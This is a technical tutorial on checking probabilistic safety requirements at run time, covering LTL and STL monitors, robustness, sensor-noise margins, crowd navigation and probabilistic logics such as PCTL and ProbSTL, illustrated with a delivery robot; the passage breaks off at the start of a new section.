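# Probabilistic safety requirements and how to check them at run time

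## What a run-time monitor does

A safety requirement states what a system must do or must never do. Some requirements are absolute, such as that a lift never opens its doors between floors. Others are probabilistic and limit how likely an event may be, for example by requiring a robot to keep its distance from people with probability at least 0.99. Engineers can check requirements before release, by testing the system or proving something about a model of it, or while the system runs. The study of how to check them while the system runs is called runtime verification. The field centres on the monitor, a program that reads a record of the system's behaviour as the record grows and reports on a requirement. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, by Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, describes the usual work as generating a monitor from a written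 specification and then using it to analyse the running system.

Run-time monitoring works well for absolute requirements but is harder to apply to probabilistic ones. The difficulty is easier to see after an example of an ordinary monitor checking an absolute requirement.

For example, a delivery robot might have to stay at least 1 metre from people. This figure is realistic, since a Singapore driving handbook cited in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) suggests the same gap for a driver passing a parked vehicle. An "encounter" begins when a person comes within 5 metres of the robot. During an encounter, the robot measures its distance to the nearest person once a second.

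### From events to a verdict

Each measurement is an event, and the recorded sequence of events from one run is a trace. For each event, the monitor checks only whether the distance is at least 1 metre and, if so, labels that step *far*. This reduces the run to a sequence of steps, each with or without the label.

The requirement has to be as precise as the trace. A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time, and a common choice for monitors is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It takes the "not", "and" and "or" of ordinary logic and adds operators that refer to later steps:

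- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G *p*: *p* holds now and at every later step ("always").
- *p* U *q*: *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that ("until").

"Always at least 1 metre from people" becomes G *far*.

There is a mismatch here. LTL formulas describe infinite traces, and a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by using three verdicts instead of two. Given the finite trace so far, the verdict is

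- *violated* if no continuation of the trace satisfies the formula,
- *satisfied* if every continuation satisfies it,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

If the robot is 0.9 metres from someone at the third sample, every continuation of the trace contains that sample, so none can satisfy G *far* and the verdict is *violated*. If the robot has run for a year without a bad sample, the next sample could still be bad, or every future sample could be good. The verdict is therefore *inconclusive*, and it stays so however long the good behaviour lasts. The reverse is true of the formula F *docked*, "the robot eventually reaches its charging dock", which a monitor can confirm as soon as the robot arrives but can never refute, however long the robot takes.

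The monitor's output is *inconclusive* after one good sample and still *inconclusive* after a million, so the definition gives no reason to read a long inconclusive stretch as even a mildly good sign. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, go further and argue that *inconclusive* is not a third truth value, only a placeholder for the absence of one.

The other two verdicts are final. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes irrevocability one of its two basic postulates about monitors (the other is that a verdict must rest on a finite part of the trace). So once a monitor for G *far* has reported a violation, it gives no further information on that run, however well the robot behaves afterwards. To keep learning, an engineer would start a new monitor for each encounter and collect a sequence of verdicts.

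Bauer and colleagues translate the formula into a finite-state machine so that the monitor can reach its verdict without storing the whole trace. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and moves from one to another as events arrive. For G *far*, two states are enough. The machine starts in *inconclusive*, stays there while the label *far* keeps appearing, and moves permanently to *violated* at the first step without it.

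Their worked example needs three states. A C++ program must not start a new thread before it has finished initialising, which in LTL is ¬*spawn* U *init*. The monitor stays in *inconclusive* until one of these events happens. If *spawn* comes first, it moves to *violated*. If *init* comes first, it moves to *satisfied*, and later threads make no difference.

The general construction builds two automata, one for traces that satisfy the formula and one for traces that satisfy its negation. In each automaton, it marks the states from which an accepted infinite continuation still exists. The monitor follows both automata as events come in. Once the automaton for the formula can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy the requirement and the verdict is *violated*. Once the automaton for the negation can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can violate the requirement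 and the verdict is *satisfied*. The monitor therefore gives its verdict at the earliest step at which the trace determines one. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but almost all the monitors that Bauer and colleagues built from a standard collection of specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

A small monitor can still be useless. In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Fischer (2025) points out that for 43 of 97 formulas from such a collection, the monitor answers *inconclusive* on every possible trace. "Every request is eventually followed by an answer" is typical, because a missing answer may still come and a new request may always arrive. The theory of monitorability covers which requirements a finite trace can ever settle.

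### Measuring the margin

A verdict of *violated* is the same for a robot that came to 0.99 metres and for one that came to 0.1 metres. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic that works with the measured quantities directly. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps "always", "eventually" and "until" from LTL, drops X because continuous time has no next step, and adds conditions on numbers and windows of real time. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that an encounter lasts four seconds. With $d(t)$ for the distance in metres at time $t$, the requirement for that encounter is

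$$\mathbf{G}_{0 \le t \le 4}\;\bigl(d(t) - 1 \ge 0\bigr).$$

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed scoring such formulas with a number, called the robustness, instead of just true or false. The robustness is the margin by which a trace satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). In the version that Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) give in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, the score of a numerical condition is the value of its expression, here $d(t) - 1$. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "always" takes the smallest score in its window and "eventually" takes the largest.

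The table shows one encounter with five samples. The fourth column gives the range of values the final robustness can still take, given the samples so far.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin $d - 1$ (m) | Possible final robustness (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | −1 to 3.6 | inconclusive |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | −1 to 1.9 | inconclusive |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1 to 0.3 | inconclusive |
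| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1 to 0.3 | inconclusive |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | satisfied |

The robustness of the whole trace is the smallest margin, min(3.6, 1.9, 0.3, 0.8, 2.7) = 0.3 metres. The range column shows what Deshmukh and colleagues call the robust satisfaction interval. Its lower end stays at −1 until the encounter is over, because the robot might still touch someone and a distance cannot fall below zero. Its upper end never rises. If the third sample had been 0.9 metres, its margin would have been −0.1 and the range would have run from −1 to −0.1. Because that whole range is negative, the monitor would have reported a violation two seconds before the end.

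This trace can end in *satisfied* because the STL formula has a last moment to check. G *far* has no last moment, so its traces never end that way. A requirement about a single encounter can therefore be either satisfied or violated, which will matter for counting encounters.

The size of the number carries information too. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the guarantee behind it: if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness 0.3, then every trace that differs from it by less than 0.3 at each moment satisfies the formula as well. For the robot this means that the verdict survives any sensor error below 30 centimetres. (A score of exactly 0 is the borderline case. Bartocci and colleagues leave it open, while Deshmukh and colleagues count it as satisfied, which agrees with "at least 1 metre".)

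The guarantee does not cover the time between samples. The monitoring tool *RTAMT* (2020) treats a signal either as a row of numbered samples or as a value that stays constant until the next sample arrives. The calculation above makes the same simplification, but a person's distance changes continuously. If it can change by up to 2 metres per second, the person could have been at 1.3 metres at the third sample, come as close as 0.55 metres, and been back at 1.8 metres for the fourth. The monitor would still have reported *satisfied* with a margin of 0.3. Faster sampling or a stricter threshold narrows this gap in the guarantee.

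### Monitoring, testing and model checking

Unlike a monitor, a model checker examines every behaviour allowed by a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. It either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that breaks the requirement. It can therefore confirm G *far*, which no monitor can do.

Getting that "yes" is often impractical, because the number of states to explore explodes as the model grows. Even with a "yes", the guarantee holds for the model and not for the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress. If the model contains only people who walk forwards, the proof does not cover somebody who steps back to let a pram through.

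Testing before release runs the real system, or a simulation of it, on inputs that engineers choose, so it can miss faults that appear only in combinations of conditions they didn't try. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with three individually simple components: a path planner, a safety system that brakes when the vehicle strays from its path towards an obstacle, and a controller that limits how fast the wheels can be steered at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept the vehicle from following its path, the safety system braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

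A monitor doesn't need a model or a list of test inputs. It treats the deployed system as a black box and observes its behavior under conditions that nobody planned. But it covers only one run, and it gives the verdict *violated* when the robot is already too close. Bartocci and colleagues suggest treating a falling robustness value as an earlier warning, so that an operator or a supervising controller can act while the value is still positive.

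A test engineer can also attach a monitor to a simulated run and stop the simulation as soon as the verdict is final. This saved Deshmukh and colleagues 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time in most of their experiments.

### Putting a probability into the requirement

Nothing so far has involved chance. A few notions from probability theory are necessary before it can come in.

A *Markov chain* is a model in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. The probability of a path is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of its steps. If a robot that is "near" a person stays near with probability 0.6 and gets "too close" with probability 0.01, then starting from "near", the path near, near, too close has probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006.

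In a *hidden Markov model*, the states still follow a Markov chain, but the observer receives only noisy observations of them. For example, the robot's camera might report 1.2 metres when the true distance is 0.9 metres. A monitor can at best calculate the probability of each true state given the readings.

Samples are *independent* if knowing the outcome of some does not change the probabilities for the others. Two distance readings from the same encounter are far from independent, since a person who is 1.1 metres away now will be about that far away a tenth of a second later. Encounters with different people on different days are much closer to independent, although a dirty lens or a crowded festival week can make their outcomes dependent.

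The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a monitor reports a violation although the requirement holds. For G *far*, this rate is zero if measurements are accurate, because the bad sample that triggers the report is itself the violation.

Now suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre away for the whole encounter with probability at least 0.99. This probability needs a more careful definition, but for now we can treat each encounter as an independent trial that the robot passes or fails. If the robot gets as close as 0.9 metres to someone walking by, the monitor for that encounter correctly reports *violated*. The 0.99 requirement can still hold, because a robot that passes with probability exactly 0.99 meets it and fails one encounter in a hundred on average.

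A monitor that declared the 0.99 requirement broken at the first failure would often be wrong about a robot that only just meets it. Over 100 encounters, its false-alarm rate would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Waiting for a second failure lowers the rate to about 26 per cent, and waiting for more lowers it further, but never to zero. Even a hundred failures in a row are possible for a robot that meets the requirement, though extremely improbable. Failures therefore can't prove the 0.99 requirement broken in the way that one close approach did for the "always" requirement.

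## Why requirements for learning-based systems include probabilities

Absolute requirements are easier to monitor, but a robot working among people can't meet one such as "always at least 1 metre". This is the usual reason engineers require "at least 1 metre with probability 0.99" instead.

The delivery robot knows its distance from people only through its sensors and learned perception, which is software trained on example images to pick out people in the camera picture. Both make errors at some rate. A distance reading may be off by a few centimetres, and the perception software will occasionally miss somebody in a dark coat. People are also unpredictable. A child on the far side of the pavement may turn and run at the robot, and nothing the robot has observed rules this out. Even a parked robot can't be sure of staying a metre away from people, since anybody can walk up to it.

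A learned policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) can also add randomness. Some policies compute a probability for each action and then pick one at random using those probabilities, much as a language model usually picks its next word. This randomness alone doesn't rule out an absolute guarantee, because a designer can remove the unsafe actions before the policy picks. But which actions are unsafe depends on where people are and what they do next, so the first two problems still apply.

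Wing (2020) makes a broader version of this argument in *Trustworthy AI*. Traditional verification proves statements of the form *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, which means that in environment *E*, system *M* satisfies property *P*. Wing points out that when *M* is a learned model, both *M* and *P* become probabilistic. The model computes with probabilities and takes its inputs from a world best described as a random process, while definitions of properties such as fairness and privacy use expected values or differences between probabilities. She proposes proving *D*, *M* ⊨ *P* instead, where *D* describes the data the model will meet. The property needs to hold only for a suitable class of data distributions, because nobody builds a model to work on arbitrary data. For the robot, this means that the probability of 0.99 always applies to a particular mix of streets, weather and pedestrians.

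Wing also cautions that describing unseen data may require the same assumptions used to build the model. She suggests checking *D* with separate statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives two reasons for including probabilities in requirements. The first is that conventional verifiers often let the environment do more than it really can. In rush-hour traffic, the paper argues, this produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. The second is that many learning algorithms come with probabilistic guarantees, so engineers need logics that can express them. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reasons for adding probabilities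 to a NASA requirements tool.

Even so, the requirement for the whole system does not strictly need to include a probability. Seshia and colleagues' example of a system-level requirement, that a vehicle keep a minimum distance from every object, contains no probability, and they call it straightforward to specify. Whether a system can meet such a requirement depends on whether its errors have a limit.

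### The margin for a noisy sensor

Suppose that a reading from the robot's distance sensor is the true distance plus an error *e*, which stays the same throughout an encounter. From one encounter to the next, *e* follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1 metres. The robot allows for this with a safety margin *m*, steering so that its lowest reading in the encounter is exactly 1 + *m* metres. The true distance at that moment is 1 + *m* − *e*, so the robot keeps its metre exactly when *e* is at most *m*. The probability of this is

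$$P(e \le m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most *z*.

Φ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so every finite margin leaves some chance of a violation. For a probability of 0.99, the margin is 2.33 × 0.1 metres, or about 23 centimetres, because Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99. The robot therefore has to keep its readings above 1.23 metres.

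| Required probability | Margin in standard deviations | Margin for σ = 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.23 m |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.31 m |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 0.37 m |
| 0.999999 | 4.75 | 0.48 m |
| 1 | no finite margin | no finite margin |

The robot needs a larger margin if each sample has a new error and the robot corrects its position each time. Five samples at the closest distance give it five chances to fail. Splitting the permitted failure probability of 0.01 equally leaves 0.002 for each sample, which requires a margin of 2.88 standard deviations, or 29 centimetres. With 100 samples, the margin is 37 centimetres. If the errors are independent and the encounter never ends, no margin can keep the total failure probability within 0.01.

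*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a starker example. A system's next position is the position its controller chooses plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the system must stay less than 1 away from zero. Even if the controller always makes the best choice, which is zero, the system fails with a probability of at least 30 per cent at each step. Its chance of still being safe after ten steps is about 2 per cent.

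Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, gave two constructions for controllers meant to keep a system safe with probability 1 under Gaussian noise. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to show that the theorem for one construction is false, and gives a new proof for the other. The remaining guarantee doesn't cover the delivery robot because, as the 2023 paper discusses, it relies on controls that can grow without bound, which no motor can supply. With noisy sensors, Clark's result also requires the estimated state to stay within a given bound of the true one, and the sensor in the calculation above sometimes fails to meet this condition.

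The 23-centimetre margin depends on the accuracy of the Gaussian model, particularly in its far tail, where engineers have the least data. A margin also doesn't protect a person the robot never detects. If the perception software misses one person in 200 and every miss leads to a violation, the robot must avoid a violation in the remaining encounters with probability 0.99/0.995, which raises the margin to 26 centimetres. If the software misses one person in 50, no margin is large enough to reach 0.99 overall.

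### What caution costs in a crowd

Widening a robot's safety margin by a few centimetres has little effect on an empty pavement but can close every gap in a crowd. Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, above a certain level of congestion, the planner classifies all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes needless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces the problem partly to overly conservative predictions, which together block every possible movement. But it reports that even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot also needs a model of how people and robots make room for each other. Relaxing the required probability is therefore at best a partial solution.

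*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured both collisions and excess caution in simulations of a robot crossing a 10-by-10-metre area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, with ten runs for each method and setting. One rival planner treated error bounds on its forecasts as hard constraints. The bounds came from conformal prediction, a method that uses past prediction errors to set a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The planner had few collisions, but it became so cautious that most runs timed out and its success rate fell to 0 per cent in some settings. Excess caution can therefore occur with probabilistic requirements as well as absolute ones.

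Guo and colleagues' planner reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of runs in every setting of the main comparison and collided in at most 10 per cent. Its average closest distance to a pedestrian was between 0.52 and 0.79 metres, depending on the setting, so a typical run would have broken a 1-metre rule. The collision rates are rough. In a second experiment with the same type of crowd and eight pedestrians, the rate was 20 per cent instead of 10. A robot that collides in a tenth of its runs has about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs without a collision, and checking a probability like 0.99 takes far more data than this.

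Their requirement is also a rate. In the long run, the share of time steps at which the robot is too close should not exceed a chosen δ. They prove a weaker guarantee. The share of violations is at most δ, plus a term that shrinks to zero over time, plus the share of steps at which the robot had lost track of a pedestrian or could find no action that passed its safety check. An engineer can see from this bound where the remaining risk lies.

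### The case for worst-case guarantees

Real sensor errors may well have a limit. If the manufacturer can guarantee that the error never exceeds 30 centimetres, a 30-centimetre margin ensures that the one-metre requirement is met. This is the same protection as a robustness of 0.3, and the margin is only 7 centimetres larger than the margin for a probability of 0.99. For a single sensor reading, then, the probabilistic requirement offers very little benefit.

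It buys much more when errors accumulate. Suppose the robot follows somebody at a gap that it can hold steady on average, but each second the gap changes by a random amount of up to 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. To be certain of respecting the limit for ten seconds, the robot has to start 1 metre beyond it, in case all ten changes go the wrong way. Cosner and colleagues object to this style of analysis because it protects against adversarial disturbances that are uncommon in practice. They use an inequality due to Freedman, which takes account of the spread of the disturbances as well as their limit. Applied here, it says that the probability of breaking the limit within *K* steps is at most

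$$\left(\frac{v}{a+v}\right)^{a+v} e^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\text{starting margin}}{0.1}, \qquad v = K\,\frac{0.05^2}{0.1^2}.$$

For *K* = 10, a starting margin of 62 centimetres brings this just below 0.01. For *K* = 100, the margin needed is 1.67 metres, whereas certainty would require 10 metres, far more than the distance at which an encounter begins. The probabilistic calculation still assumes bounded errors, because the inequality requires a limit on how far each step can fall short of its expected value.

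*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, compares worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees are stronger, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems and deal more naturally with uncertainty, but they may miss rare events. They are also brittle under distribution shift, when the conditions of deployment differ from those in which engineers collected their data. The report recommends training systems with both kinds of guarantee in mind, and warns that exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. A delivery robot that freezes in the middle of a road crossing would be an example.

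A worst-case guarantee holds if its assumptions hold, so knowing how likely the assumptions are to hold also gives a probabilistic guarantee. For instance, an engineer might guarantee the one-metre distance on the assumption that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 30 centimetres. With the Gaussian sensor, that assumption fails in about 0.13 per cent of encounters, so the worst-case guarantee amounts to a probabilistic guarantee of 0.9987 per encounter. Seshia and colleagues recommend monitoring such assumptions while the system runs and combining a complex component with a simpler, verified backup.

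Absolute requirements are still better for what the robot fully controls. For example, the rule "never drive faster than half a metre per second while the sensor reports a person within 2 metres" refers only to the robot's own readings and commands, so a pedestrian cannot make the robot break it. A violation means something in the robot is faulty, and an ordinary monitor can check the rule at every step. An engineer can impose this rule alongside the 0.99 target. *Science of Safe AI* lists developing a language that covers both absolute and statistical definitions of safety as an open research problem.

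### Is 0.99 arbitrary?

Critics can object that 0.99 is arbitrary and that writing it down permits harm. A robot with 1,000 encounters a day could come too close to ten people and still meet the requirement. The standard reply is that an absolute rule doesn't prevent those ten close approaches either, and leaves the remaining risk unstated.

The weaker half of the objection is that the probability is arbitrary. One metre is a chosen number too, and a designer can at least calculate how much room a different probability would require. In the table above, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the permitted violations by a factor of 100 and requires another 14 centimetres. 0.99 was a poor choice if the pavement has room for that.

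The objection about harm is harder to answer, because a probability over all encounters does not show how the risk is distributed among people. Suppose that one encounter in a hundred is with a wheelchair user and that the perception software fails to recognise wheelchair users every time. The robot can fail every wheelchair user and still meet the requirement. Setting a separate requirement for each group would solve this problem, but it would mean collecting enough data on each.

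The reply is correct that an absolute rule hides differences that matter. A robot that has 1,000 encounters a day and fails in one in a hundred is almost certain to break the "always" rule on its first day. A robot that has as many encounters but fails in only one in a million still has about a 97 per cent chance of breaking the rule within ten years. A verdict of *violated* for both would hide a ten-thousandfold difference in risk. But a company that writes 0.99 into a specification without evidence has told the public no more than one that writes "always", and readers may mistake the number for a measurement.

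### Adding severity

A probability alone also doesn't measure how severe a violation is. Suppose one robot comes as close as 0.95 metres to a person in 1 per cent of its encounters, and another touches people in 0.9 per cent. Both meet the 0.99 requirement, and the second scores better. However, if severity is measured as the shortfall below 1 metre, its expected value per encounter is 0.5 millimetres for the first robot and 9 millimetres for the second.

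*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines the likelihood of a violation with its severity. Each rule has a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, then condenses the uncertain scores for a planned path into one number. If this number exceeds a threshold, the rule counts as violated by the excess. A priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked, decides between paths when the rules conflict.

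In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.001 probability that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does, and a 0.009 probability that one steps out only if the car slows down, which they take as an invitation to cross. The severity of a collision is the square of the impact speed, so it is 225 if the car holds its speed and 175 if it brakes gently. Braking gently therefore reduces the severity of a collision but makes one ten times as likely.

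| Measure of collision risk | Hold speed | Slow down gently |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Expected severity | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Average severity in the worst 1% of outcomes | 22.5 | 175 |
| Average severity in the worst 0.1% of outcomes | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

A chance constraint requires a condition on an uncertain quantity to hold with at least a given probability. Here it depends only on the first row. If it allows a collision probability of 0.001, holding speed passes and slowing down fails. Under a worst-case measure with a threshold between 175 and 225, slowing down passes and holding speed fails. A stricter designer would reject both in favour of an emergency stop or a 1-metre swerve. Either manoeuvre avoids the collision in all of the example's scenarios, but the stop breaks lower-ranked rules about traffic flow and passenger comfort,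 and the swerve breaks lower-ranked rules about keeping to the lane.

An absolute prohibition fits into the same scheme as a worst-case measure with a threshold of zero, so a rulebook can contain both "never" rules and probabilistic ones. The thresholds are still just as arbitrary. The designer must also choose a severity scale and a risk measure, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every such choice. The scheme also needs probabilities as inputs. The example's figures of 0.001 and 0.009 are given, but a designer working with a real street would have to obtain them.

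## What a probabilistic requirement can mean

The sentence "the robot stays at least 1 metre from people with probability at least 0.99" leaves open what the 0.99 is a proportion of. It has at least four readings:

- Of all the ways a run could go, weighted by how probable they are, at least 99 per cent keep the distance throughout.
- At every moment, the sensor readings so far make it at least 99 per cent probable that the nearest person is a metre or more away.
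- Whenever an encounter begins, the robot has a probability of at least 0.99 of keeping its distance until the encounter ends.
- In the long run, the robot is at least a metre from everyone for at least 99 per cent of the time.

The delivery robot's requirement of 0.99 applies to a whole encounter. A robot can meet a requirement under one reading of its wording and fail it under another, and checking each reading requires different data.

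### Over all possible runs

The standard language for requirements about all possible runs is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994. Its formulas describe a Markov chain. Mavridou and colleagues use a more permissive version, PCTL*, which has two kinds of formula. A state formula Φ is true or false in a state of the chain. A path formula Ψ is true or false of a path, meaning one sequence of states that the chain could go through. The grammar is

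$$\Phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \Phi \wedge \Phi \mid \neg \Phi \mid P_{\sim p}[\Psi]$$

$$\Psi ::= \Phi \mid \mathbf{X}\Psi \mid \Psi\,\mathbf{U}\,\Psi \mid \Psi\,\mathbf{U}^{\le n}\,\Psi \mid \Psi \wedge \Psi \mid \neg \Psi$$

where *a* is a label such as *far*, ∼ stands for <, ≤, > or ≥, and **U**<sup>≤*n*</sup> is an "until" with a deadline of *n* steps. F and G abbreviate combinations of these operators. The new part is the probabilistic operator *P*. A state *s* satisfies $P_{\ge p}[\Psi]$ exactly when

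$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{the path satisfies } \Psi) \ge p,$$

where Pr<sub>*s*</sub> is the probability over all paths that start in *s*. As Katoen explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, *P* is the probabilistic counterpart of "for every path" and "for some path" in an older logic without probabilities, and the result is still Boolean.

At each step in the state "near", the robot stays near the person with probability 0.6 and gets too close with probability 0.01. With probability 0.39, the person leaves and the encounter ends. The probability *x* of ever getting too close satisfies *x* = 0.01 + 0.6*x*, because the robot either gets too close at the next step or stays near and faces the same risk again. So *x* is 0.025, and the robot keeps its distance with probability 0.975. This is below 0.99, so $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ is false in the state "near",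 as it would also be if *x* were 0.9.

A threshold of 1 doesn't always turn the formula back into an absolute requirement. Suppose each attempt to dock succeeds with probability one half. Then $P_{\ge 1}[\mathbf{F}\,\textit{docked}]$ is true because endless failure has probability zero, even though the chain contains a path on which the robot never docks. In contrast, $P_{\ge 1}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ is true only if every path satisfies $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}$, because a path that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and those steps have a positive probability.

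The requirement $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ covers all the runs a system could produce, including those that never happened. Evaluating it takes either a model with transition probabilities or many separate runs under the same conditions, but a monitor sees only one run. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, distinguishes probability bounds from run-time verdicts. A probability bound depends on how well the model fits measured behaviour, while a run-time verdict concerns a single trace and can be wrong if that trace omits relevant events.

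### Over uncertainty about the present

At any given moment, the distance from the robot to the nearest person has a definite value, but the robot has only noisy readings of it. A probability can describe how certain it is, given those readings, that the distance is at least a metre.

In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor built chance constraints of this kind into signal temporal logic, for use in designing controllers. The result is probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL). Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, describe its probabilistic condition as

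$$\Pr\bigl(f_{x_t}(\text{signal}(t)) < 0\bigr) > \text{threshold},$$

where the random quantity *x<sub>t</sub>* makes the function *f* random while the signal itself stays an ordinary number. For the robot, the signal could be the distance reading *r*(*t*), the random quantity its error *e<sub>t</sub>*, and the function 1 − (*r*(*t*) − *e<sub>t</sub>*), which is negative when the true distance is more than 1 metre.

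Tiger and Heintz propose a related logic, ProbSTL, in which the signal is itself uncertain. At each moment, a state estimator such as a Kalman filter combines the readings so far into a probability distribution for the true value. In simplified form, the syntax is

$$\varphi ::= \top \mid \Pr(E) \ge p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\varphi,$$

where ⊤ is "true", *I* is a time window and *E* is an event such as "*d* ≥ 1". To evaluate Pr(*E*), the monitor adds up the estimated distribution over all the values for which *E* holds. The robot's requirement becomes

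$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\Pr(d \ge 1) \ge 0.99\bigr).$$

Tiger and Heintz illustrate the difference with a drone that must stay above 3 metres. Its best estimate of its height is above 3 metres, so an ordinary STL formula applied to the estimate holds. But the probability of being above 3 metres is only 0.90, so the probabilistic formula fails. Similarly, the delivery robot can break its requirement without anybody moving. If it estimates its distance from a person as 1.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the probability of being at least a metre away is 0.9987. If rain on the lens doubles the standard deviation, the probability drops to 0.933, which is too low. The robot can also meet the requirement while standing right next to somebody its perception software has missed, because the requirement doesn't test whether the estimated probabilities are accurate.

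The same notation covers predictions. In ProbSTL, $\Pr(d_{2|0} \ge 1) \ge 0.99$ refers to the distance two seconds from now, as estimated now. Checking the predicted distance leaves the robot time to brake, but Tiger and Heintz point out that this relies on predictions that never understate the risk.

Of the four readings, this one is the easiest to check at run time, because the monitor needs only the system's own probability distribution at each step, and a single run supplies that. Tiger and Heintz's monitor rewrites the formula with each new sample. It evaluates the parts about the present and keeps a new formula for the rest of the run, so it doesn't have to wait for the run to end. The rewritten formula can grow exponentially in the worst case, though Tiger and Heintz cite experience that this isn't a problem in typical applications.

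### At every step, or for the whole run

The ProbSTL formula above has "always" outside the probability, so it constrains the probability of being safe at each step, whereas the PCTL formula $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ has it inside and constrains the probability that the whole run is safe. If the robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For the whole run to be safe with probability 0.99, each step would need to be safe with probability about 0.9999.

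Requiring each step to be safe with probability 0.99 doesn't, by itself, guarantee any chance that a whole run of 100 steps is safe. If the failures always come together, so that a run has either 100 bad steps or none, the whole run is safe with probability 0.99. But if every run has exactly one bad step, equally likely to be at any position, each step is still safe with probability 0.99 and no run is ever safe, which is worse than if the failures were independent.

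Tiger and Heintz find the same effect when they plot a drone's true altitude against 95 per cent intervals around the estimate. They calculate a 72 per cent chance that the true altitude falls outside its interval at least once in 25 observations.

The probability of a safe next step can also depend on the current state, and then neither requirement implies the other. In the Markov chain above, the formula

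$$P_{\ge 1}\bigl[\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{near} \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{X}\,\textit{far}])\bigr]$$

is true, because the next step from "near" is safe with probability exactly 0.99. The encounter as a whole is safe with probability only 0.975. For the reverse case, suppose that the robot has a 0.005 probability of ending up in a narrow doorway where the next step is certain to be too close, and that it is otherwise always safe. The whole run is then safe with probability 0.995, but the requirement on the next step fails in the doorway.

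A probability per step also depends on the sampling rate. Switching from one sample a second to ten changes what "0.99 at every step" permits in a minute, even if the formula stays the same. For limiting harm to people, a probability for the whole encounter is usually better. ProbSTL can't express this directly because its probability statements contain no temporal operators. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a version of PrSTL in which the probability can apply to a whole temporal formula, and its tool estimates that probability from many sampled trajectories.

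### Given an encounter

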